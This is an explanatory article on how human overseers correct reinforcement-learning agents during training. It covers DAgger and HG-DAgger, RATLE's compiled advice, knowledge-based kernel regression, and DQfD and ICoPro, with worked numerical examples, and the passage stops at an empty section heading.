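# Learning from human interventions during reinforcement-learning training

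## How a person can correct an agent while it learns by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This usually takes many trials, and on a real machine some errors break equipment or hurt people. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore experimented with having an overseer correct the agent during training. The overseer is most often a person, but can also be a program or another model.

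An *intervention* is a moment in training when the overseer blocks or replaces the agent's action. If the overseer then controls the agent for one or more steps, the intervention is a *takeover*, and the action the overseer supplies in place of the agent's is the *corrective action*. A correction can act on several parts of the learning algorithm, and the choice of part affects how fast the agent learns and how much work the overseer has to do.

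### States, actions and the value of an action

Suppose a car has to pass a parked van and reach the end of the street. Several times a second, the car's computer (the *agent*) receives a *state*, which consists of the car's position in the lane, heading, speed and distance to the van. The agent picks an *action*, such as steering left or holding straight. The environment then returns a *reward*, here 1 for reaching the end of the street and 0 at every other step. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

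The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come. A *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the effect of discounting for γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Suppose steering left at once gets the car to the end of the street in 15 steps, hesitating first takes 17, and holding straight crashes it into the back of the van. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The three actions therefore have Q-values of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.

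The agent does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* does so by comparing each estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. If steering left is valued at 0.50, the step brings no reward, and the best action in the next state is valued at 0.87, the target is 0.99 × 0.87 = 0.86. With η = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.54. Repeated updates like this spread the value of the reward backwards from the end of the street towards the van. This is slow when nearly every reward is zero, but the same mechanism will also spread a corrected value to the states that lead up to it.

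Every step produces a record (s, a, r, s′), called a transition. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, and training draws random batches from it, so data from one drive can be used in many updates. The update above uses the estimated value of the best next action, regardless of who was steering when the car recorded the transition. Q-learning is therefore an *off-policy* method, meaning that it can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. Murphy's overview explicitly includes human demonstrations among these actions.

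*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters directly so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. In their basic form they are on-policy, which means that their gradient estimates are valid only for actions drawn from the current policy, so a human's steering actions cannot simply be added to the batch. The estimates are also noisy. *Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise by training two networks, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that chooses actions. In the off-policy versions common in robotics, the actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high Q-values. This suits continuous actions such as steering angles, because the actor outputs an angle directly and no search over all possible angles is needed at each step.

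Whatever the method, the agent must sometimes try actions that it does not yet rate highly, or it will never discover better ones. It commonly does this by picking a random action with some small probability. A random action could make a car hit a parked van, which is a good reason to have an overseer.

### Cloning a driver, and how small errors grow

A person's driving can also train a policy without any reward. *Behaviour cloning* records the action an expert takes in each state and uses supervised learning to fit a policy to these pairs. Because an expert stays near the middle of the lane, the recordings hold few examples of a car that has drifted to the edge. When the cloned policy drifts there, it has little training data on how to recover, so it errs again and drifts further.

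*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert it imitates. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and the loss per step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil the steps that follow. With ε = 0.001, the excess loss can reach 10 on a drive of 100 steps and 40 on a drive of 200 steps.

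In a kart-racing experiment, a person steered around a floating track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy at all, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get away from it.

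Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts from a policy cloned from expert data and then repeats a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states that it reaches.
2. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.

The expert may also share control with the agent during data collection. At each step, the expert has control with probability β, which shrinks from round to round. With one lap of data per round, a kart trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

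The corresponding guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error on states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most performance that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with the task length T. If one mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than T²ε.

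Later theory has made the contrast less clear. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain cloning already achieves linear growth if it trains with the logarithmic loss (the negative log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action), the expert is deterministic, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Consulting the expert online cannot improve on that without further assumptions about the class of policies.

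Continuous actions are a harder case. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Committing to several actions at a time can prevent this, as can training on sufficiently varied expert data. This is a worst-case result. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with continuous actions by imitation, they found that error did not grow with task length once they had normalised the rewards.

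The bounds do not show how much DAgger's idea helps on a given machine. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested this more cleanly in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, where they trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. They trained two policies with 26,373 labels each. The policy cloned from labels on the expert's states succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes, and the policy trained on labels for the learner's own states succeeded in 87.8%. With more than four times as many labels, cloning still reached only 78.8%. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated scene, not a person who could tire of labelling.

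### Letting the human decide when to take over

People are worse suited to DAgger's procedure. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, pointed out that a driver who names the right steering angle without being in control gets no feedback from the car. If control switches at random between the driver and the agent, the driver gets some feedback, but the wheel seems to respond late, and people change their behaviour to compensate, which makes their labels worse.

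In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the novice policy drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes uninterrupted control, steers back to safety and returns control to the novice. Only the states and actions from these recoveries go into the training set. Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid. Both methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the novice gained more of the control. On a real car among simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Those counts come from five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and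 colleagues took them only as a sign that the method deserved further trials.

The method requires an overseer to watch throughout and notice danger in time. Alternatively, the robot can request help. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), ThriftyDAgger does this when several copies of the policy disagree, which it treats as a sign that the state is unfamiliar, or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) bases the request on a general-purpose reward model that scores progress. With these approaches the person does not have to watch constantly, but will not be alerted if the robot fails to detect a problem.

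All of these methods imitate the person's corrections, so they cannot improve on clumsy ones. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger as a baseline on a real robot arm. HG-DAgger reached 86.7% success at pushing a block into place but only 5% at picking up a plug and inserting it into a socket. Their own method, which combines human corrections with a task reward, reached 100% and 91.7% on the same tasks, using the same 20 demonstrations.

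### Who chose the action

One rule describes how actions come about in almost all training of this kind. Let I be 1 if the overseer intervenes and 0 if not. In the notation of Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, slightly simplified, the policy that generates the data is

π_b(a | s) = (1 − I) · π_agent(a | s) + I · π_human(a | s)

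The car takes the agent's proposed action unless the overseer intervenes, in which case it takes the overseer's. DAgger decides at random when the overseer's action replaces the agent's, while HG-DAgger lets the human decide. If the overseer can only block the agent's action, the car takes a harmless default action instead, such as braking.

This *mixed behaviour policy* complicates value learning. Suppose the agent chooses to drive straight towards the van and the overseer steers left. The recorded next state has the car safely in the left lane, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had gone straight. Peng and colleagues note that this makes a TD update for the rejected action impossible, because the update needs the next state that action would have caused. For the same reason, one cannot simply attach a penalty to the rejected action and run ordinary Q-learning.

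Mixing the overseer's actions with the agent's also makes the agent look better than it is. The overseer keeps the car out of situations the agent alone would have driven it into, so success during training is partly due to the overseer. A fair evaluation runs the final policy without the overseer.

### Where a correction can enter

The same correction, steering left around the van, can affect learning at six places.

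| Entry point | What the correction changes | In the example of the van |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | Units and weights that encode the overseer's advice | A rule "van close, left lane free: steer left" becomes part of the network |
| Q-value targets | The numbers to which the critic fits its estimates | Steering left gets a high target, holding straight a low one |
| Policy loss | An *imitation loss* that pulls the policy towards the corrective action | The gap between the agent's angle and the human's adds to the loss |
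| Reward | The signal that the agent maximises | The step that provoked the takeover earns −1 |
| Replay buffer | The mix of transitions in the training batches | The human's steering makes up a fixed share of each batch |
| Executed action | What happens in the world, with no change to the learning rule | The car misses the van, and training goes on from the left lane |

Many systems use more than one of these. PVP, by Peng and colleagues, works through the Q-value targets, and RLIF, by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), works through the reward.

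*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that human feedback depends on how well the learner currently performs. For example, a driving instructor praises a wobbly turn in the first lesson but not in the tenth. When feedback is used as reward, an algorithm that treats the praise as a fixed property of the turn will learn the wrong value for it. Takeovers probably shift in the same way as the overseer comes to trust the agent.

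For an off-policy method, storing the person's corrections in the replay buffer is the least intrusive option because it leaves the update rule unchanged. *ReF-HIL* argues that this omits the judgement behind the intervention, which is that the robot should stop what it was doing. An imitation loss acts on the policy directly, but it keeps pulling the policy towards the person's actions even after the agent has found better ones. When Luo, Wang and colleagues added such a loss to their method on a cable-routing task, the policy succeeded in 45% of attempts after about 70 minutes, against 90% without the loss. They ran each version only once.

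### What a correction costs

Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning methods by their *sample efficiency*, the performance reached for a given amount of interaction with the environment. They measure interaction in environment steps, counting every executed action, whether the agent or a person chose it. A simulator can run these steps quickly, but a robot that takes ten commands a second needs an hour for 36,000 of them.

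The *intervention rate*, the share of training steps under the overseer's control, measures only part of the human effort. It leaves out demonstrations recorded beforehand, so a method that relies on them can seem to need less human work than it does. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, counted both demonstration and intervention data while training a simulated drone to land on a small platform. For the same amount of human interaction, demonstrations followed by interventions gave better landings than demonstrations alone and used 32% less data on average, since an intervention covers only part of a flight. Neither the intervention rate nor the amount of data includes time spent watching, so a person who supervises for an hour without touching the controls adds nothing to either.

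Wall-clock time more closely reflects the resources a laboratory uses, if the reader knows what it includes. The *ReF-HIL* robot took 18 to 63 minutes, excluding pretraining, to reach 90% success, depending on the task.

Accidents during training are another problem, and the finished policy's success rate does not reflect them. In DAgger without shared control, the expert only labels actions, so the car may crash even while the expert is giving the correct label. Takeovers prevent some of these crashes if the overseer reacts fast enough. But the prevented crashes are then missing from the training data, and an agent that has never hit the van has no transition from which to learn how bad hitting it is.

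## Advice written as program code: RATLE, 1994 to 1996

Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994) describes an agent that learns to play a video game by Q-learning, using a neural network to estimate the Q-value of every action. An observer watches the agent and can at any time write it an instruction in a small programming language. A compiler turns the instruction into new units and weights in the Q-network, and the agent then continues learning from reward. Maclin named the system RATLE (Reinforcement and Advice-Taking Learning Environment) in a 1995 thesis.

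Such advice changes the Q-values that the agent uses to choose later actions. It is not strictly an intervention, because the observer does not block or replace the agent's next action. A written rule applies in every state that meets its conditions, including states the observer has never seen, whereas an observer who steps in to name the right action corrects one decision in one state.

### The game and the advice language

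The agent moves around a board that holds food, obstacles and enemies. At each step it can move or push in one of four directions, or do nothing. It earns 0.7 for each piece of food and 0.9 for pushing an obstacle into an enemy, and it loses 1 if an enemy catches it. A program divides the agent's surroundings into sectors and gives the network the percentage of each sector that each type of object occupies, rather than a picture of the board.

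Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture for a course at Kansas State University, gave samples of the language. The simplest statement is an if-then rule. Cut down to a single action, one of the samples looks like this:

```
IF    An Enemy IS (Near AND West) AND
      An Obstacle IS (Near AND North)
THEN  MoveEast
```

The full version recommends a two-step plan, east and then north, which takes the agent around the obstacle. The language also has loops. Another sample applies when the agent is surrounded, an enemy is near, and there is an obstacle to the east that it can push. The advice is to keep pushing and moving east until the agent is no longer surrounded or has nothing left to push.

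Somebody has to define words like "near" and "surrounded" beforehand in terms of the sector percentages, so that the compiler can replace each word with a calculation on the network's inputs. Later advice can build on terms that the network already contains. The new rule then adds units next to the old definition without replacing it.

### From a rule to a hidden unit

The translation extends KBANN, a classification method that Towell and Shavlik developed in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. KBANN builds a network from a set of roughly correct rules, keeping their structure and giving each condition and conclusion its own unit. Ordinary training on examples then corrects the rules' errors. KBANN builds the network before training starts, whereas RATLE adds units to a network that may already have played a thousand games.

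A hidden unit is a unit between the network's inputs and its outputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and passes the total z through the sigmoid function:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output h, called the unit's activation, lies between 0 and 1. The compiler can represent the rule above with a unit that has a weight of 4 on each of two inputs, "enemy near and west" and "obstacle near and north", and a threshold of 6. If both conditions hold, z = 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the activation is 0.88. If only one holds, z = −2 and the activation is 0.12. If neither holds, z = −6 and the activation is close to 0. The unit therefore approximates a logical AND.

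Lowering the threshold to 2 turns the same unit into an OR, because one true condition is now enough to bring z to 2. A condition that must be false gets a weight of −4. For example, a rule that applies when an enemy is near and no obstacle is in the way would have weights of 4 and −4 and a threshold of 2.

Larger weights would represent the logic more exactly, but training would change them more slowly. With weights of 10 and a threshold of 15, the activation would be 0.993 when both conditions hold and 0.007 when only one does. Training adjusts a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid, h(1 − h), which is 0.105 at an activation of 0.88 and 0.0066 at 0.993. A unit with weights of 10 would therefore learn about 16 times more slowly from the same error than one with weights of 4.

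The compiler then links the new unit to the output for MoveEast. Suppose this link has a weight of 0.5, and that in some state the network outputs 0.60 for MoveEast and 0.80 for MoveNorth. Without the advice, the agent would go north. When both conditions hold, the advice adds 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 to the value of MoveEast, raising it to 1.04, and the agent goes east. When only one condition holds, the advice adds 0.06 and the agent still goes north.

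Plans and loops also require memory, because the right action depends on what the agent has just done. For the two-step plan, the compiler adds a unit that records that the plan has begun. At the next step, the network receives that unit's previous activation and the agent's last action as inputs. A second new unit activates when the plan has begun and the last action was MoveEast, and it raises the value of MoveNorth. In a loop, similar units lead the agent from the last action back to the first until the stopping condition holds.

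### How experience refines or overrides a rule

Once the new units are in place, the learning algorithm treats them like any others. Continuing the example, suppose that the agent follows the advice and it turns out badly. The temporal-difference target for MoveEast is only 0.50, while the network had estimated 1.04. The error is −0.54. With a learning rate of 0.1, the link from the advice unit to MoveEast changes by

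0.1 × (−0.54) × 0.88 = −0.048

and falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the target stays at 0.50 and no other weight changes, MoveEast drops below MoveNorth after eight such updates, and the agent stops following the rule. In practice the other weights change too and absorb part of the error.

The weights on the two conditions also change, but much more slowly. In the first update, each goes from 4 to about 3.997. The network therefore tends to change its estimate of how good the advised action is before it changes the circumstances in which the rule applies. Over many games it can do both, and can also learn exceptions by adding links from other inputs to the advice unit.

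RATLE has no separate procedure for judging advice. As Nandivada explained, it relies on continued Q-learning to correct for poor advice. The agent therefore has to act on a bad rule to find out that it is bad. In a game it loses a few points this way, but on a real machine each bad outcome could be a collision.

### What advice was worth in the game

In the first experiment that Nandivada reported, the agents trained for 1,000 games, received one piece of advice and trained for 2,000 more. The comparison agents trained for 3,000 games without advice. Maclin and Shavlik tried four pieces of advice and measured average total reward per game on a separate set of test games.

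| Advice | Reward | Enemies eliminated | Food collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four raised the reward by 30% to 52%. Maclin and Shavlik reported the differences as significant with 99% confidence, but Nandivada objected that they had not named the statistical test.

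The other columns suggest that the agents used the advice. Those advised on eliminating enemies eliminated almost three times as many as the agents without advice, and those told what to do when surrounded survived the longest. But even with the advice about enemies, more than half of the extra reward came from food. Per game, the agents collected 0.41 more pieces of food, worth 0.29 in reward, and eliminated 0.29 more enemies, worth 0.26. Agents with the Surrounded advice lived 41% longer than the comparison agents but collected only 13% more food, which is why this advice had the smallest effect on reward.

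In a second experiment, the agents received their advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, and reached about the same final performance in each case. An observer can therefore wait to see what the agent gets wrong before writing advice, although the agent misses the extra reward it would have earned with earlier advice.

Nandivada considered it a weakness that the agent had received only one piece of advice. In their longer paper, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), Maclin and Shavlik gave agents further advice later in training and found further gains in reward. They also found their method more powerful than a naive technique for using advice.

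Maclin's thesis includes a similar comparison. According to its abstract, on the publication list of the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, RATLE agents in two simulated worlds outperformed both agents that received no advice and agents that received instructions but did not refine them. If the benefit had come entirely from the instructions, the agents that did not refine them should have done equally well. This is the best evidence for putting advice into a trainable network instead of programming the agent to obey it.

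The four pieces of advice in the table were all sensible, so the scores do not measure how well an agent recovers from harmful advice. Later researchers tested that with other methods.

### Advice as a penalty on the Q-function

In RATLE, advice sets the starting values of some weights, and nothing afterwards holds them there. The Wisconsin group later developed an alternative called *knowledge-based kernel regression*, in which advice remains part of the training objective. It is based on support-vector regression, a method that fits a function to data while penalising large weights. The agent chooses its Q-functions to minimise

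model size + C · data misfit + μ · advice misfit

The model size is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The data misfit measures how far the Q-functions are from the values the agent has observed in play, and the advice misfit measures how far they violate the advice. The constants C and μ determine how much each misfit counts. Advice is thus a *soft constraint*, which the agent can violate, but with a penalty.

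At first, such advice put a bound on the Q-value itself, so the adviser had to know what a good value was. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice About Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, let the adviser say only that one action is better than another. In simulated football, for example, a player who is within 15 metres of the goal and has a wide enough angle past the goalkeeper should prefer shooting to passing. In mathematical terms,

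Q_shoot(x) − Q_pass(x) ≥ β

for every state x that meets the conditions, where β is the smallest acceptable margin.

This looks like an infinite number of constraints, one for each state. It reduces to a few because the Q-functions are weighted sums of the state's features and the conditions are linear inequalities, written together as Bx ≤ d. Let w and b be the weights and the constant term of each action's Q-function. By the duality theorem of linear programming, and as long as some state meets the conditions, the preference holds in all such states exactly when there is a vector u with no negative entries for which

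Bᵀu + w_shoot − w_pass = 0 and −dᵀu + b_shoot − b_pass ≥ β

In an example where distance x is the only feature, Q_shoot = 1.00 − 0.03x and Q_pass = 0.40. The advantage of shooting shrinks with distance, to a minimum of 0.15 at 15 metres. With β = 0.10, the Q-functions satisfy the advice, and u = 0.03 meets both conditions. If long shots often miss and the data instead favour Q_shoot = 0.80 − 0.03x, passing is better by 0.05 at 15 metres, so the Q-functions fall 0.15 short of the required margin. The agent accepts the resulting penalty of μ × 0.15 if avoiding it would add a larger penalty for fitting the data poorly.

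The group tested knowledge-based kernel regression in KeepAway, a task in the RoboCup robot football simulator. One team tries to keep the ball from the other within a small area, and the player with the ball decides when to hold it and whom to pass to. KeepAway is considerably harder than the board game because distances and angles vary continuously and other players are moving. The agents used the advice effectively.

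Advice can also come from a program. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, by Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, an agent learned one RoboCup task, and a program then searched its experience for rules about when each action succeeds. These rules became advice for an agent learning a different task. A person still had to match the objects and actions in the first task to those in the second. The rules were often imperfect for the new task, but the penalty formulation let the second agent benefit from them anyway. In a 2009 thesis on these methods, Torrey found that each one either raised performance at the start of the new task or made learning faster.

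### Advice that only changes what the agent tries first

Neither of these approaches guarantees that an agent will recover from bad advice. Q-learning with a neural network may fail to converge even without advice, and a penalty with a large μ can preserve a bad preference indefinitely. A method from 2017 avoids the problem by using advice only to guide exploration.

It modifies R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a table of what each action does in each state. Until an action has been tried often enough in a given state, the table lists it as leading to the highest possible reward, so planning with the table steers the agent toward untried actions. In the modified version, advice determines which untried actions come first. The adviser writes in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which can express instructions like "always avoid potholes".

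The advice does not delete any action from the table, so the agent can still discover a route through a pothole if that route is best, which a strict ban would prevent. For this reason, the method guarantees convergence to an optimal policy when actions have predictable results, and to a nearly optimal one when the results are partly random. In randomly generated grid worlds, agents given good advice needed fewer training steps to learn a strong policy. The method was also robust to deliberately adversarial advice in tests in a world with random outcomes.

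Because the agent is free to ignore advice, the method is unsuitable for preventing accidents. An agent told to "always avoid potholes" may still drive into some while it explores. The method also requires a finite list of states and actions, as well as background knowledge, supplied in advance, about how actions relate to the conditions in the advice.

### Who names the conditions

All of these methods reduce the amount of experience the agent needs, but they require somebody to specify in advance which features of a situation matter. This was fairly easy in the board game, where the inputs already measured how much of each sector enemies or obstacles occupied, so a short formula could define "near". If the inputs were camera pixels, the compiler would have no input for "enemy near and west" to which it could attach a weight of 4. Another system would first have to recognise the enemy. Defining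 such terms is part of the human effort, even though the observer may later need only a few lines to write a rule.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A driver may know that a car is about to skid without being able to state the speed and steering angle at which this happens. A rule with the wrong threshold can still help, since learning can adjust the threshold, but a rule that leaves out the decisive condition helps the learner little.

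*Object-focused advice*, a technique from 2016, requires less of the teacher. Each piece of advice pairs an object with an action, such as jumping to the right for a coin, and the agent learns where to apply it. The teacher speaks in ordinary language, and a program uses the sentiment of each statement to tell recommendations from warnings. Once adjusted to miss fewer warnings, the program was right about 85% of the time. Agents with this advice did better than those without any, and they could recover from adversarial advice. The quality of the advice depended partly on how it was collected, because teachers under a heavy cognitive load were liable to give poor advice.

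## Demonstrations and corrections weighted inside Q-learning: DQfD and ICoPro

A record of a person playing a game consists of screens and button presses, so it needs no terms defined in advance, unlike advice written for RATLE. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) used such records in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* to train agents on Atari games directly from screen images. Their method, DQfD, extends the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for every action.

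In DQfD, the person plays before training starts and never reacts to the agent, so there are no interventions. But DQfD gives human actions extra weight inside Q-learning, and later researchers applied the same mechanism to corrections made during training.

### Why Q-learning fails on demonstrations alone

Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from demonstrations in the replay buffer, but they don't correct the values of actions the demonstrator never took. Suppose a recording shows a driver steering left around the van, and the untrained network outputs 1.0 for steering left and 1.2 for holding straight. A TD update on this recording changes only the value of steering left. No recording shows a car holding straight, so no update lowers the 1.2 to its true value of 0. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so it holds straight and hits the van.

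The error also spreads to earlier states, because the TD target for the step before this one becomes 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.19 instead of the correct 0.85. An agent that was already driving would eventually hold straight, crash and correct the estimate, but an agent training only on recordings cannot.

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem: if the data contain only good actions, the network cannot distinguish states where only the demonstrated action is good from states where every action is. In the paper's tests on a racing simulator, Q-learning trained on demonstrations alone failed completely.

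### The large-margin loss

DQfD therefore adds a term that compares the demonstrated action a_E with all the others:

J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The margin ℓ is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for any other. In the example, steering left scores 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 and holding straight scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the loss is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. If nothing else changes the two Q-values, gradient descent raises the value of steering left and lowers the value of holding straight at the same rate until they reach 1.5 and 0.7. The loss is then zero because steering left leads by the full margin of 0.8.

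This loss depends only on the differences between the actions' Q-values. Adding 10 to every Q-value would leave the loss unchanged, so the agent still needs the TD loss to learn how much reward a state leads to.

The two losses can also conflict. In the original van example, steering left at once was worth 0.86 and hesitating first was worth 0.84. If the driver steers at once, the margin loss pushes the value of hesitating towards 0.06, while TD updates from the agent's own attempts pull it back towards 0.84. The margin loss at least ranks the two actions correctly in this case, but if the driver had hesitated, it would have pushed the value of steering at once below that of hesitating.

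### Four losses and a replay bonus

The full loss is J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2.

| Term | Coefficient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| J_DQ, one-step TD error | 1 | Fits Q-values by ordinary TD learning |
| J_n, ten-step TD error | 1.0 | Carries a reward back ten steps in a single update |
| J_E, large-margin loss | 1.0 | Ranks the person's action above the others |
| J_L2, squared size of the weights | 0.00001 | Discourages overfitting to a small set of demonstrations |

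The one-step term uses double Q-learning to reduce Q-learning's tendency to overestimate action values. The current network picks the best next action, and an older copy of it, the *target network*, supplies that action's value.

The agent first trains on 750,000 batches of demonstrations and then starts to play. It adds its own transitions to the buffer, overwriting the oldest of them when the buffer is full, but keeps the demonstrations permanently. The margin loss continues to apply only to the demonstrations.

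DQfD draws its batches by prioritised replay, which favours transitions that the network predicts badly. The probability of drawing a transition is proportional to p^0.4, where p is the size of its latest TD error plus a small constant. That constant is 0.001 for the agent's transitions and 1.0 for demonstrations, so the agent keeps replaying demonstrations that it already predicts well. If a demonstration and an agent transition both have a TD error of 0.1, the agent draws the demonstration 2.6 times as often. If both errors are zero, the ratio is about 16.

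To limit the bias this causes, the algorithm scales down updates from frequently drawn transitions. This correction is partial at first and becomes full during training. After that, the bonus still affects how often the agent draws a demonstration, but in principle it no longer changes the demonstration's average effect on the network's updates.

### What the demonstrations gained

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. One person played each game three to twelve times, producing between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game. They compared DQfD with a DQN that used prioritised replay and multi-step TD learning but no demonstrations, and with an agent that only imitated the person.

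DQfD's advantage was largest early in training. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than the comparison agent in 41 of the 42 games, and the comparison agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. But when each agent was judged by its best three million steps, DQfD was ahead in only 20 games. Its large final gains were mostly in games with rare rewards, such as *Private Eye*, where DQfD reached 42,457 points and the comparison agent reached 154.

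Hester and colleagues tested DQfD with individual losses removed on two games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q-Bert*. Without the margin loss, the agent started with a much lower score and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered the initial score almost as much. Two simpler methods that put demonstrations in the replay buffer without a supervised loss both did much worse than DQfD.

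### Can the agent surpass the demonstrator?

DQfD beat the demonstrator's best score in 14 of the 42 games, while pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in all 42. The agent without demonstrations also beat the demonstrator's best score in 11 of the 14 games where DQfD did, so in most of them the demonstrations weren't needed to beat that score. The clearest exception is *Hero*, where the demonstrator's best score was 99,320, DQfD averaged 105,929, and the agent without demonstrations averaged 22,290.

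The margin loss can hurt an agent's performance if the demonstrations are poor. Gao and colleagues built a small grid world with two routes to the goal and demonstrated only the longer one. DQfD kept to that route even after training in the grid. Their method, which learns from the rewards in the demonstrations and has no separate imitation loss, found the shorter route. In the racing simulator, replacing 30% of the demonstrator's actions with bad ones substantially hurt DQfD, though less than it hurt behaviour cloning.

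In *Observe and Look Further* (2018), a successor to DQfD, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues used the demonstrations more sparingly. They fixed the share of demonstrations at 25% of each batch and applied the margin loss only to the person's best playthrough of each game. Their best agent beat the score of that playthrough in 34 of the 42 games. In a six-game test, removing the margin loss made no significant difference, but removing the demonstrations severely reduced scores in games where rewards were rare. They had also changed the network, planned over a longer horizon and collected experience with 128 parallel actors, so the lighter use of demonstrations explains at most part of the improvement. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), the best share of demonstrations was again surprisingly small, but not zero.

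### ICoPro: corrections between rounds of training

DQfD assumes that the agent receives the right reward and that all human input arrives before training. Researchers soon relaxed both assumptions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined DQfD with a reward learned from human preferences. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), the resulting agents surpassed the demonstrator in 3 of 9 games, the same proportion as DQfD. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), the agent asks for demonstrations during training and learns from them with the margin loss.

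Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combined mid-training corrections with a *proxy reward*, one that only approximates what the designer wants. Their method, ICoPro, shows a labeller short clips of the agent's recent behaviour. The labeller can name a better action for one step of a clip or accept the clip as it is. The agent has already carried out its own action by then, so this is a corrective action without an intervention. Training repeats three phases:

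1. **Data collection.** The agent acts for a set number of steps, 5,000 in most of the Atari games, and stores the transitions with their proxy rewards. The labeller then reviews a few clips.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The network trains on all the labels so far, using the margin loss with a margin of 0.05. This phase ends when the network ranks the corrective action first in 98% of the labelled states.
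3. **Propagation.** The network trains on the proxy reward with one-step and multi-step TD losses. Margin losses keep it from forgetting the corrections.

TD learning propagates the corrected values to earlier states. But it cannot learn from the corrective action, because the agent never took it, so the margin loss has to keep that action's Q-value the highest during propagation.

### Pseudo-labels and the balance between two signals

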